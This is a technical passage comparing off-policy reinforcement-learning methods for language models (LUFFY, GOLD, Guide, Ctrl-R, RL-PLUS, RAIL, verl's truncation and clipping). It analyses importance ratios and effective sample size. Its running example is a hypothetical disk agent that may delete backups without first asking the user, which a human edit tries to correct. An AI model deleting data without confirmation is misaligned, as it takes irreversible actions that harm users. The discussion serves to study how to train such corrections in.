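Yan and colleagues trained mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, with about 45,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1's solutions to them. They tested on six mathematics benchmarks and on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. LUFFY averaged 50.1 on the mathematics, against 45.5 for on-policy training and 44.1 for SFT on the same solutions. On the other questions it scored 57.8, ten points above SFT but only half a point above on-policy training. (The 6.2-point gain in the paper's abstract is over an earlier model from another group.)

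The advantage held for three other models. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LUFFY scored 38.0, compared with 30.0 for on-policy training and 31.9 for SFT. On a harder set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, never found a correct answer during on-policy training and so got no reward, but it improved steadily with LUFFY.

In the ablation, the constant denominator did not produce the gain on its own. Mixing in outside solutions with a denominator of 1 and no shaping gave 44.4, about a point worse than using no outside solutions. Adding shaping raised the score to 47.8, and also removing clipping from the model's own tokens raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped on-policy training, where shaping lowered the score to 42.0. Performance also depended on γ. Of five values between 0.05 and 0.5, 0.1 gave the best score, which was the headline 50.1. This suggests that Yan and colleagues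 compared the values on the same benchmarks that they report.

A later retest changes the comparison with SFT. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two bugs in the software behind the SFT baseline. The more serious one was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When the optimizer ran on the CPU to save memory, it received only the first part of each batch's gradient. LUFFY ran on different software, so this bug weakened only the SFT baseline.

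| Method | Mathematics, Yan and colleagues | Mathematics, retest | Other questions, Yan and colleagues | Other questions, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 | 44.8 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 | 57.8 | 58.0 |

Corrected SFT beats LUFFY on mathematics, even against LUFFY's originally reported score. The gap is much wider on Llama-3.1-8B, where SFT scores 33.9 and LUFFY 14.4. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once per model because of the cost, and LUFFY still does better than SFT alone outside mathematics. They also leave open whether LUFFY would help a model that has already had proper SFT. But the original evidence that LUFFY improves on SFT for the trained task no longer holds. The bugs don't affect the comparison with on-policy training, although LUFFY's rerun score of 46.3 is less than a point above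 the 45.5 that Yan and colleagues reported for on-policy training.

Yan and colleagues also compared the models' own solutions to 1,000 held-out problems with DeepSeek-R1's, using BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation. The scores were 8.8 for on-policy training, 44.8 for LUFFY and 57.5 for SFT. The LUFFY model wrote its solutions without any outside text in its context, so much of DeepSeek-R1's wording had clearly transferred to it during training, even though the outside tokens had small initial weights.

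### GOLD, and when unlikely tokens are worth learning

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) used a constant denominator before LUFFY did. It introduced GOLD, a method for training models to summarise, translate and write questions from human examples. Pang and He didn't know how likely the human writers were to produce each text, so they gave each of the N examples a probability of 1/N and everything else 0. GOLD trains only on those examples, so the constant denominator rescales every gradient equally, and Pang and He could drop it. They also used each token's own ratio instead of the product of the ratios, and acknowledged that this is biased.

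In LUFFY, the size of the constant denominator matters because the outside tokens share a batch with the model's own tokens, whose ratios are near 1. Without shaping, a denominator of 0.5 instead of 1 would double the outside solution's influence.

Pang and He wanted their models to neglect unlikely text. They believed that ordinary training spreads probability over everything a person might write, so the model produces too much poor text. Weighting by the model's own probability concentrates training on examples that are already likely under the model. In question writing, this raised the BLEU score from 14.2 to 16.1, but the perplexity of held-out human questions rose from 29 to 158, which means the model gave them much lower probability. This suits a question writer but not the disk agent, which has to learn a question that has low probability under its current model. Their method, GOLD,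 also allowed a minimum weight, and they tried values up to 0.2. A minimum of 0.1 would give the token with probability 0.001 about ten times the weight that LUFFY's shaping gives it.

The same weighting has since reappeared in SFT without reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's SFT gradient by the token's probability. They argue that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a hidden weight of 1/π, which becomes huge for unlikely text, and that multiplying by π removes it. After training on 100,000 mathematics examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.2 on five benchmarks with their method and 23.6 with ordinary SFT.

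Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, show where weighting by probability stops working. They sorted tasks by the average probability that the model gave to the training text before fine-tuning. Weighting by probability clearly beat SFT in mathematics, where this average was about 0.8, and matched it in medical reasoning, where it was about 0.5. SFT won on text puzzles unlike anything in the model's earlier training, where the average was about 0.01. In mathematics, ordinary SFT that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 did about as well as weighting by probability, so most of the gain there seems to come from not training on unlikely tokens.

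This seems to conflict with LUFFY's result, where the score improved when shaping put more weight on tokens below almost the same threshold. But the two results may be compatible, because the experiments used different solutions and, even with shaping, LUFFY gives unlikely tokens at most a quarter of the push that SFT does. It plausibly matters why a token is unlikely, though the data support this only weakly.

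 An author's odd phrasing is safe to skip, whereas a step that the model has never learned to take is not.

A safety edit can contain both likely and unlikely tokens. The ten tokens of the confirmation question have an average probability of 0.65, between the medical and the mathematical texts, so weighting by probability looks harmless on average. But the first token has a probability of only 0.001, lower than the average for the puzzles on which SFT won. Li and colleagues compared whole datasets rather than single decisive tokens, so their results don't show which rule would teach the disk agent to ask.

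### What the weight no longer measures

With a denominator of 1, the weight is no longer an importance ratio, and the weighted average is biased. Suppose the editor asks the user in 90% of corrections and lists the folder in the other 10%, while the current agent would ask in 20% of cases and list in 80%. Out of 100 corrections, the 90 questions have a weight of 0.2 each and the 10 listings 0.8 each, for totals of 18 and 8. The weighted estimate of how often the agent asks is then 18/26, or 69%. True importance ratios would give the correct 20%, and they would average 1 instead of 0.26.

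With the denominator set to 1, the ESS also stops being a reliable measure of how far the agent is from the editor. Suppose half the tokens in a batch are certain and the other half are choices among 100 equally likely options, and the agent and the editor agree on all these probabilities. Every true ratio is then 1, and the ESS is 100% of the number of tokens. With a denominator of 1, the weights are 1 for the certain tokens and 0.01 for the others, and the ESS is 51%, because the weights vary with how predictable each token is.

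Yan and colleagues argue in an appendix that shaping reduces the variance of the weights. They assume that the weights average 1, as true importance ratios do. But when the denominator is 1, no weight can exceed 1, so the average reaches 1 only if the model is already certain of every outside token. Shaping also moves small probabilities further apart. For example, 0.001 and 0.05 become 0.0099 and 0.33.

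The case for the method is that a useful direction matters more in a training step than an unbiased estimate. SFT isn't an unbiased estimate of the reward gradient either, and Lv and colleagues conclude that neither choice is fully justified in theory. Seven of the eight solutions in a LUFFY group still have proper ratios, and the outside solution drops out once the model succeeds without it. True denominators might not help much, since in the worked example the editing model's saved probabilities changed the edit's weight by a factor of only 5.5.

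This defence is reasonable, but it means that results have to justify the method, and by that standard SFT followed by reinforcement learning currently looks better. Yan and colleagues also test only mathematical reasoning with checkable answers, on models of roughly 7 billion parameters or fewer. Chen and colleagues later used LUFFY as a baseline on agent tasks, but none of the experiments described here involves training on a safety edit. Skipping an unlikely step matters more in the disk example, because a model that skips one in a DeepSeek-R1 solution can often reach the right answer by another route, while a disk agent that skips the unlikely first token of the question may well delete the backups.

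A method can also avoid the denominator by not training on the outside tokens. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the first part of a correct solution and trains it only on its own continuation. On three sets of competition problems, this beat both LUFFY and a method with clipped importance weights by more than 10 points. Accuracy also rose on problems presented without the opening, even when every training problem had included one. For the disk agent, this method would train only what the agent does after the inserted question. The update would not directly raise the probability of asking, so the agent would have to learn to ask indirectly, as the mathematics models learned to solve problems without the openings.

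## Using or estimating the editor's own probabilities: Guide, Ctrl-R and RL-PLUS

LUFFY uses a constant denominator in the importance ratio because DeepSeek-R1's solutions came without token probabilities. A developer who controls the editing model can save its token probabilities. Guide gets them from a model that works with a hint, and Ctrl-R gets them from a known rule for steering the model's output. RL-PLUS estimates the denominator because it has only outside solutions whose probabilities are unknown.

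### Guide: the same model with a hint

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) have a model attempt each mathematics problem several times. If every attempt fails, they add a hint to the prompt and let the model try again. GPT-4o writes the hints from reference solutions, with instructions to suggest an approach without giving away the calculation. The model still writes the whole solution itself, and the tests contain no hints.

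For a token *y* in a hinted attempt at problem *x*, the importance ratio is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,\text{hint},\,y_{<t})}$$

The denominator includes the hint because the model had it when it produced the text, but the numerator leaves it out because the trained model won't be given it.

Suppose the disk agent gets the hint "check with the user before deleting anything", and this raises the probability of the confirmation question's first token from 0.001 to 0.6 and of its second from 0.05 to 0.5. The last eight tokens stay at 0.8 each. The ratios are 0.0017 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 1 for each of the last eight. As with a denominator of 1, most of the update goes to the last eight tokens, and the update to the first token's logit is about 1/120 as large as the update to each of theirs.

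Nath and colleagues compared three versions of the loss. Training was unstable when they left the hint out of the denominator, which treats a hinted attempt as if the model had produced it unaided. With the hint in the denominator and the usual clipping, training diverged after about 50 steps. The most stable version kept the hint in the denominator and removed the clipping.

Guide attributes the divergence to clipping, which it says inflates the small ratios of hinted attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the standard clipping rule, which leaves small ratios unchanged in successful attempts. In failed attempts, the rule removes the gradient from tokens with small ratios, so the model stops learning from those mistakes. That could also destabilise training, but the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

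The method also reshapes the ratios, as LUFFY does, so its results don't show how the plain ratio would perform. It multiplies each ratio *w* by 1/(P₉₀ + *w*), where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the ratios in that attempt. In the disk example P₉₀ is 1, so the push on the closing tokens falls by at least half, while the push on the first token barely changes.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.0 with Guide, 49.3 with ordinary GRPO and 40.4 with SFT on the reference solutions. When Nath and colleagues allowed longer answers, Guide's lead over GRPO shrank to 0.3 points for this model but was 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. Giving hints on every problem lowered the score to 41.0, even though the importance ratio had a seemingly correct denominator.

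A limitation of exact correction becomes clear if we use the ratio ρ(y) for a whole attempt and hold the advantage A(y) fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\text{hint})}\big[\rho(y)A(y)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(y)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average update without any hint. In the disk example, the hint raises the probability of the full question from 8.4 in a million to 5%, but each such attempt gets a weight of 0.00017. The hint makes the rare behaviour show up in ordinary-sized batches, which reduces noise, but an exact correction cancels its effect on the average update. Guide uses single-token ratios and reshapes them, so it doesn't fully cancel the hint's effect.

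Nath and colleagues' own theorem points the same way. The extra improvement it attributes to Guide is proportional to the probability that the model succeeds without a hint, so it disappears if that probability is zero. (One step of the proof treats the hinted gradient as a rescaled copy of the unhinted one, which is not true in general.)

### Ctrl-R: steering with a known rule

*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) introduces Ctrl-R, which steers a model during generation towards phrases chosen to represent ways of reasoning. For example, backtracking requires the text to contain "let me go back", "try another way" or one of two similar phrases.

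At each token, a small auxiliary model estimates γ, the probability that the finished text will contain one of the phrases if the main model writes this token next. The auxiliary model is a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences for which a computer can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations efficiently. Ctrl-R multiplies the main model's probability for each candidate token by γ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

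$$\mu(x_t)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t)\,\gamma(x_t)}{Z_t},\qquad \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t)}{\mu(x_t)}=\frac{Z_t}{\gamma(x_t)}$$

Here μ is the behavior policy and Z is the rescaling constant. Ctrl-R samples from μ, so the denominator is exact even when the auxiliary model's estimates are poor. Once the phrase has appeared, γ is the same for every token and the remaining ratios are 1.

The product of these ratios over the whole text, *w*, has a simple meaning if γ is accurate. Z is then the probability of eventually writing the phrase before the token is chosen, and γ is that probability afterwards. Neighbouring factors cancel, leaving

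$$w=\prod_t\frac{Z_t}{\gamma(x_t)}=P(\text{the model writes the phrase unaided})$$

If the disk agent asks the user in some form in 2% of runs, and the phrase list covers all those forms, every steered run in which it asks has a weight of 0.02. The weight measures how rare the behaviour is rather than any particular sentence. Because all the weights are equal, the ESS is at its maximum even though the agent hardly ever asks.

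The weights in the experiments varied widely, and many were below one in ten million. Some of this variation must reflect differences between problems and phrases, but some probably comes from errors in the auxiliary model, which sometimes pushed the main model into text to which the main model assigned very low probability. In one example, the main model solved a geometry problem, then drifted into gibberish and produced the required phrase in a sentence about plundered soldiers.

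Ctrl-R weakens the correction by raising *w* to the power β, where β = 1 gives the full correction and β = 0 gives none. The main experiments use β = 0.2, which turns a weight of one in a million into 0.063. A run with that weight still counts, but much less than an ordinary one.

The language-model experiments start from Qwen3 models that have already had 960 steps of reinforcement learning, and continue training with or without steering. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6 without steering. With steering, it averaged 31.8 at β = 0, 33.9 at β = 0.2 and 32.5 at β = 1. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 54.9 without steering and 56.3 with steering at β = 0.2. These differences are small, and each benchmark score comes from the best checkpoint for that benchmark. Different values of β were compared only on the smaller model.

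The changes in behaviour matter more for transfer. At β = 0.2, the trained model more often worked backwards, backtracked and looked for patterns in small examples on test problems, where nothing steered it. At β = 1, its reasoning stayed close to that of the model trained without steering. This fits the calculation for Guide, in which an exact correction removes the average effect of the intervention. With no correction, the absurd texts counted as much as the good ones, and the useful patterns became less common than in ordinary training.

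In Ctrl-R, a very small weight was a fairly good sign of bad text, and accuracy fell as the weights got smaller. It would be unsafe to assume the same of human edits, because an annotator's question can be clear and appropriate yet have a tiny probability under the agent. Annotators often write a question because the agent is so unlikely to ask it.

### RL-PLUS: a mixture in the denominator

RL-PLUS uses the same 45,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solutions as LUFFY. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, write the unknown outside policy as π_ω and give each outside token the ratio

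$$\rho_t=\frac{2\,\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_\omega+\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The denominator is the average of the outside policy's probability, π_ω, and the recent checkpoint's, π_old. Since π_ω can't be negative, the ratio can't exceed 2π_now/π_old, which is about 2 as long as training has changed the model only a little since that checkpoint. Suppose the agent and the checkpoint both give a token a probability of 0.5 and the outside policy gives it 0.0001. The ordinary ratio is 5,000, but the ratio with the mixture is just under 2.

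RL-PLUS uses a version of *multiple importance sampling*, which treats a batch from several sources as samples from one mixture. If a share α of the batch comes from a policy equal to the current one, no weight can exceed 1/α. For a batch with seven fresh attempts and one outside solution, this limit would be 8/7. RL-PLUS instead uses equal shares and applies the mixture only to the outside solution, so its estimate is biased. Dong and colleagues accept this bias in return for lower variance.

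The bound helps little with a newly edited token, because its ratio is usually too small rather than too large. If the agent gives the first token of the confirmation question a probability of 0.001 and the editing model gives it 0.6, the mixture raises the ratio from 0.0017 to only 0.0033.

Dong and colleagues also say that including the old checkpoint solves the problem of behaviour that the outside source never produces. Their bias formula doesn't support this. In the expected estimate, each outcome's contribution to the average reward has a relative error of

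$$\frac{\pi_\omega-\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_\omega+\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

If the editor never writes an unconfirmed deletion, its π_ω is 0 and the error is −1, so the estimate still omits it. Only the agent's own attempts, which RL-PLUS also trains on, can include one.

Computing the ratio still requires a value for π_ω. Dong and colleagues consider two candidates, the old checkpoint and a uniform distribution, and give each a 50% chance of being the true source. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is then the average of the two. This average is "Bayes-optimal" only under these assumptions, which are implausible because neither candidate resembles DeepSeek-R1 or a human annotator.

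The uniform part also depends on an arbitrary scale. Dong and colleagues set the uniform probability to 1 to simplify the analysis, but a uniform choice among 100,000 tokens would give each a probability of 0.00001. The table compares the resulting ratios before training, when the current and old probabilities are equal.

| Token's probability under the agent | Denominator of 1 | RL-PLUS, uniform probability of 1 | RL-PLUS, uniform probability of 0.00001 |
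|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0040 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

With a uniform probability of 1, RL-PLUS gives unlikely tokens an almost constant denominator of 1/4. Lowering that probability to 0.00001 makes it treat the edit almost like the agent's own text. This change alters the first token's ratio by a factor of about 330, although it adds no information about the editor.

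To help the model learn unlikely tokens, RL-PLUS also multiplies the advantage by (1 − π) raised to a chosen power, which gives less weight to tokens the model already expects. With a power of 1 and the uniform probability set to 1, the gradient on the first token's logit is about a tenth of the gradient on each closing token's logit. With a plain denominator of 1, the ratio is 1/160.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL-PLUS averaged 53.4 across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for GRPO. It averaged 50.9 without the change to the advantage. Dong and colleagues also report 45.5 without multiple importance sampling, but every score in that row matches the one for GRPO, so that ablation seems to remove the outside solutions altogether and doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture.

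Two other variants are more informative. Using only the old checkpoint in the denominator gave 41.7, and using only the outside policy gave 44.6, although that also required a placeholder for the unknown probability. Both scores are below GRPO without outside data. The mixture clearly worked better in these experiments, even though its denominator contains almost no information about DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that the benefit comes from keeping the weights in a useful range, not from estimating DeepSeek-R1's probabilities well.

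RL-PLUS's comparison with SFT needs the same caution as LUFFY's, because Dong and colleagues report the same SFT baselines that Limozin and colleagues later corrected. The corrected score for SFT followed by reinforcement learning is 57.0, which is higher than RL-PLUS's score.

### RAIL: changed sampling without a correction

RAIL (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing What Policies Learn From*) changes how an agent explores but keeps the standard training objective. A small controller chooses uncertain points in an agent's run and generates 4, 8 or 12 further continuations from each. It also chooses the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common when above 1. The controller learns which choices produce a mix of successes and failures, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose attempts all get the same reward.

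Both choices change the data distribution. Branching overrepresents the states that the controller selects, and a higher temperature changes the token probabilities. Suppose the disk agent can only start the question, with probability 0.001, or delete, with probability 0.999. At RAIL's temperature of 1.6 for operating-system tasks, the chance of starting the question rises to 1.3%, so the correct ratio for that token is 0.076. Without this ratio, each sampled question has about 13 times the influence it would have under an exact correction.

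The gradient that Zhang, Mao and colleagues give has no factor for either change. They keep the standard objective to isolate what the controller learns about sampling, whereas many earlier methods changed both sampling and the training rule. This makes the experiment cleaner but does not show that the uncorrected gradient is unbiased.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, RAIL completed 33.3% of the operating-system tasks, compared with 27.5% for GRPO with 32 attempts per task. On a web-shopping benchmark, the figures were 45.9% and 41.7%. RAIL used fewer than half as many attempts as GRPO. The ablations vary the controller's options and training schedule but don't add a correction, so they can't show whether one would help.

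Ctrl-R did worse without the correction, while RAIL evidently worked without it. This may be because Ctrl-R can force a phrase into a text where it makes no sense, while RAIL only samples more adventurously from the agent. RAIL also lets the environment respond to every sampled action. An annotator's edit has neither safeguard unless the developer replays the run.

### Estimating a person's probabilities

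None of these methods estimates what a particular person would write. The obvious way to do this is to fine-tune a language model on the annotator's edits and use its probabilities as the denominator, but those probabilities depend heavily on how long the developer trains the model.

If the estimate starts from the agent's checkpoint, every ratio is 1 before fine-tuning. If the developer trains the model until it has memorised the edits, the model gives each one a probability near 1, which is the denominator LUFFY uses. For the confirmation question, the weight of the whole edit can therefore fall anywhere from 8.4 in a million up to 1, depending on when training stops.

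Scoring each edit with a model trained only on other edits avoids memorisation, but it doesn't reveal the alternatives the annotator might have written in this context. Suppose one annotator always asks about the backups in the same words, while another chooses among 100 wordings with equal probability. The developer has one edit from each, but the correct denominators are 1 and 0.01, so the weights should differ by a factor of 100. Edits to other traces help only if the annotator's habits carry over between traces.

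The developer could estimate the editor's probabilities by having an annotator edit the same step repeatedly, but this would be expensive. Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of half its value takes about 400 independent rewrites. For the rewrites to be independent, the annotator would also have to forget the earlier ones.

Small errors grow quickly when the ratio covers a whole edit. The estimated ratio is

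$$\frac{\pi}{\hat\beta}=\frac{\pi}{\beta}\times\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}$$

where β̂ is the estimate of the editor's probability β. If the estimate is 10% too low for each of 30 tokens, the ratio is about 24 times too large. As Dong and colleagues show for a wrong denominator in general, the factor β/β̂ also multiplies each outcome's contribution to the expected result. Collecting more edits doesn't remove this bias if the estimate stays wrong.

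Even errors that go in both directions can make ESS misleading. Suppose the agent and the editor have exactly the same distribution, but the errors in the estimated log-probabilities are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 per token. For 30-token edits, the long-run ESS is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N}\to e^{-30\times0.3^2}\approx 7\%$$

The large variance comes entirely from the estimate and does not indicate whether the agent will adopt the correction. Single-token ratios reduce the variance, giving an ESS of about 91% under the same assumptions, but they leave out how likely the agent is to reach each token. A mixture limits the effect of an estimate that is much too low, but not of one that is too high.

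It is much easier to estimate how often a person makes a decision than how often they write a particular sentence. If an annotator inserts a question of any kind in 45 out of 50 similar traces, the estimated probability of asking is 90%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the agent asks in 2% of its own runs, the ratio for asking is about 0.022. This ratio measures the gap in behaviour, but it doesn't provide denominators for the individual tokens.

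Guide suggests a more practical way to use a human edit. The agent can take the annotator's correction as a hint and write its own version, while the software saves the probabilities. The agent is then trained on its own wording, and the environment can respond to that wording. However, the agent may ignore the hint. In *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control*, verbal hints about reasoning raised the average scores of the two language models by less than half a point, and produced some of the desired patterns only rarely. A model that also takes images gained 1.9 points.

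If the annotator chooses among the agent's drafts, the saved probabilities need a further adjustment. Suppose the annotator accepts one draft in four on average. A wording the annotator would always accept is four times as common among the accepted drafts as among all drafts, so the denominator of its importance ratio should be four times the saved probability. For a wording the annotator accepts only sometimes, the developer also needs to know how often it is accepted.

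## Clipping and truncating the weights

RL-PLUS keeps importance ratios from growing too large by changing the denominator. Most training software keeps the denominator and limits the ratio, either by *clipping*, which stops a token's gradient once the ratio has passed a bound, or by *truncation*, which caps the weight at a fixed maximum but keeps using the token. Neither method supplies the missing probability for an edited token, but the choice between them affects how much of the edit the agent learns.

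### Truncation and rejection in verl

verl is an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, documents how it handles off-policy data. The typical case is a run that the same model sampled under slightly different conditions, such as lower numerical precision or an older checkpoint. Li also lists expert demonstrations as a use. However, verl needs a recorded probability for every token, which a person's demonstration or edit lacks.

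verl starts from the difference between the training software's log-probability for a token and the recorded one. It limits this difference to between −20 and 20 to prevent numerical overflow, then converts it to a ratio ρ. Next it caps the ratio at a threshold C, which is 2 by default. The cap can apply to each token's own ratio or to the product over the whole response:

$$w_t=\min(\rho_t,\,C)\qquad\text{or}\qquad w_{\text{seq}}=\min\Big(\prod_t\rho_t,\;C\Big)$$

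In the second case, every token in the response gets the same weight. Li gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for tokens and 2 to 10 for whole responses. There is no lower limit, so small weights stay small. Optionally, verl then divides the weights by their batch average so that they average 1.

Rejection, a separate mechanism that is off by default, removes tokens or whole responses from the loss if their ratio falls outside a range such as 0.5 to 2. For a whole response, verl can test the product of the ratios, their geometric mean or an estimate of the KL divergence.

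Because rejection has a lower bound, it can damage an edit that truncation would leave unchanged. With a denominator of 1, the first two tokens of the disk agent's confirmation question have ratios of 0.001 and 0.05, and the other eight have ratios of 0.8. Truncation changes none of them. Token-level rejection with a range of 0.5 to 2 removes the first two, so training covers the wording of the question but gets no gradient from the decision to ask it. Sequence-level rejection removes all ten tokens, because the product of their ratios is 8.4 × 10⁻⁶.

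### How clipping differs from truncation

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the method from which GRPO takes its clipping rule, maximises the following quantity for a token with advantage A:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest bound, and ε is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the expression stops increasing once the ratio exceeds 1.2, so the gradient is zero from there on. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero below 0.8. With truncation, the gradient is

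$$\min(\rho_t,\,C)\;A\;\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

which shrinks relative to the plain ratio but never disappears because the ratio is large. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, stresses that the software must treat the weight as a constant here. Otherwise it would also differentiate the weight, which adds a term that is not part of the reward gradient.

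Suppose the developer recomputes the denominators at the start of each batch and then makes several updates on that batch. The first token of the question starts with a probability of 0.001, and if the edited run has a positive advantage, the token stops receiving gradient at 0.0012. A closing token can go from 0.8 to 0.96 before it reaches the same bound. If each batch containing the edit raised the first token's probability by 20%, it would reach 0.5 after 35 such batches. A large update can overshoot the bound, though, and updates to other tokens can also raise the probability. With one update per batch, clipping has no effect, because all the ratios are still 1.

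The difference is larger if the developer keeps the denominators from before training. The first token's probability has since risen to 0.5, so its ratio is 500, while the other nine tokens still have ratios of 1. The table shows the push on each token's logit before multiplying by a positive advantage.

| Rule | First token | Second token | Each closing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token ratios | 250 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
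| Token weights truncated at 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Clipping at 1.2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Token rejection outside 0.5–2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Sequence weight truncated at 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Sequence rejection outside 0.5–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the advantage is positive, truncating token weights keeps the largest update on the decision to ask, whereas clipping removes that update and continues to train the wording. If the scoring procedure treats the edited run as a failure because the agent paused to ask, the advantage is negative and clipping's upper bound doesn't apply, so the update lowers the first token's probability with the full ratio of 500 as its weight. Truncation limits the weight to 2 whether the advantage is positive or negative.

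verl can combine the two rules. By default it recomputes the probabilities at the start of each round of training, which gives a third policy, π_old, between the recorded one and the current one. The truncated weight is π_old/β, and clipping applies only to π_now/π_old. For the first token, the weight is 2 and the clipping ratio starts at 1, so the token can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before its gradient stops. verl also has a faster mode, which Li recommends for efficiency, that skips this step and clips against the recorded probability. With this mode's default loss, the first token gets no gradient at all.

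There is some evidence that truncation works better than clipping on ordinary off-policy data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with several versions of the weight. The average over four benchmarks was 47.3 without any ratio, 48.1 with the plain ratio, 49.1 with GRPO's clipping and 54.4 with truncated token weights. They attribute clipping's weaker result to discarding the learning signal from highly off-policy tokens. But the model had generated all the training text itself, so the comparison doesn't cover tokens as improbable under the model as those in a safety edit can be.

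Li and colleagues' own method accepts each token with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio of any candidate token at that position. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and the others keep their ratio. This raised GRPO's average to 52.6. The method can change the expected gradient, although Li and colleagues say it doesn't, because the rejected tokens no longer follow the behavior policy and their old ratios are therefore wrong. It also can't be applied to a human edit, because it needs the annotator's probability for tokens the annotator didn't write.

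### Effective sample size and bias after truncation

With the old checkpoint's probabilities in the denominator, the edited run's weight of 500 reduces the ESS of the eight-run batch to about 1.03. Truncating that weight at 2 gives

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{(7+2)^2}{7+2^2}\approx 7.4$$

Truncation brings the ESS close to its maximum, even though the data, the agent and the editor are unchanged. A developer who wants to use ESS as a warning therefore has to compute it before truncating the weights.

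verl logs ESS as a fraction of the batch, and sample code in its guide gives a warning below 0.3. The guide specifies that verl logs the largest weight before the cap, but does not specify this for ESS. If ESS comes after the cap, the warning will rarely appear. When no weight exceeds C, each squared weight is at most C times the weight itself, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N}\;\ge\;\frac{\bar w}{C}$$

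where $\bar w$ is the average weight. With the default cap of 2, ESS can fall below 0.3 only if the average weight is below 0.6.

The other diagnostics include the mean and spread of the weights, the share of weights above the threshold, the share of tokens rejected, the perplexity under both policies, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. The sample code also warns if the mean weight is below 0.5 or above 2, if the standard deviation or the chi-squared divergence exceeds 1, or if the absolute value of the KL divergence exceeds 0.1.

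All of these depend on the recorded probabilities. If a developer fills in the missing probabilities for an edit by recomputing them, the edited tokens show no divergence. If the developer enters 1 instead, the quantity verl logs as KL(β‖π) becomes the average negative log-probability, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. This is 1.17 for the confirmation question alone, well above the warning level. In a run with 190 other tokens whose ratios are 1, it falls to 0.06, which is too low to trigger a warning.

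Truncation makes the weighted average biased. Instead of averaging over the current policy π, the capped weights average over whichever is smaller, π or C times β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\beta}\big[\min(\rho,C)\,f(z)\big]=\sum_z \min\big(\pi(z),\,C\beta(z)\big)\,f(z)$$

Suppose an old version of the disk agent asked in one run out of 1,000, and the current version asks in half its runs. The true weight of a run with a question is 500. With a cap of 2, the questions contribute 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 to the average instead of 0.5, while the deletions contribute the correct 0.5. Rescaling the weights to average 1 raises the estimated share of runs with a question to only 0.4%. With a cap of 10, the rescaled estimate is still only 2%. Li describes capped sequence weights as unbiased, but this holds only if no weight reaches the cap.

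The bias affects tokens that the current policy produces much more often than the behavior policy did. In the edited run, only the weight of the question's first token exceeds the cap, and that token most needs the correction. The closing tokens, which caused no problem, keep their exact weights.

This bias matters more for measurement than for training. In the table above, the truncated rule still pushes the first token more than any other, while the uncapped weight of 500 would let one run determine nearly the whole update. But a developer who uses the same capped weights to estimate how often the agent now asks will underestimate the rate and conclude that the training has failed.

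### Missing old logits

Truncation and clipping can also fail when the behavior policy was an earlier version of the agent. Agent runs vary a lot in length, so many systems generate them on one set of machines and train the model on another. The model may change several times before a long run finishes.

*Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is about π_old, a probability that asynchronous RL systems often lose. π_old is the probability that the training software would have given a token with the same model weights that the sampling software used. The sampling software records its own probability, β, for each token, but a developer needs π_old as well to separate software differences from the effect of training. The system may have discarded those model weights by the time the run reaches the training machines.

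The developer can still compute the total ratio, π_now/β, because π_old cancels out of it. But without π_old, the developer can't limit the two sources of change separately. Software differences need a tight limit on both sides of 1, whereas PPO's clipping limits the ratio only in the direction the advantage pushes it.

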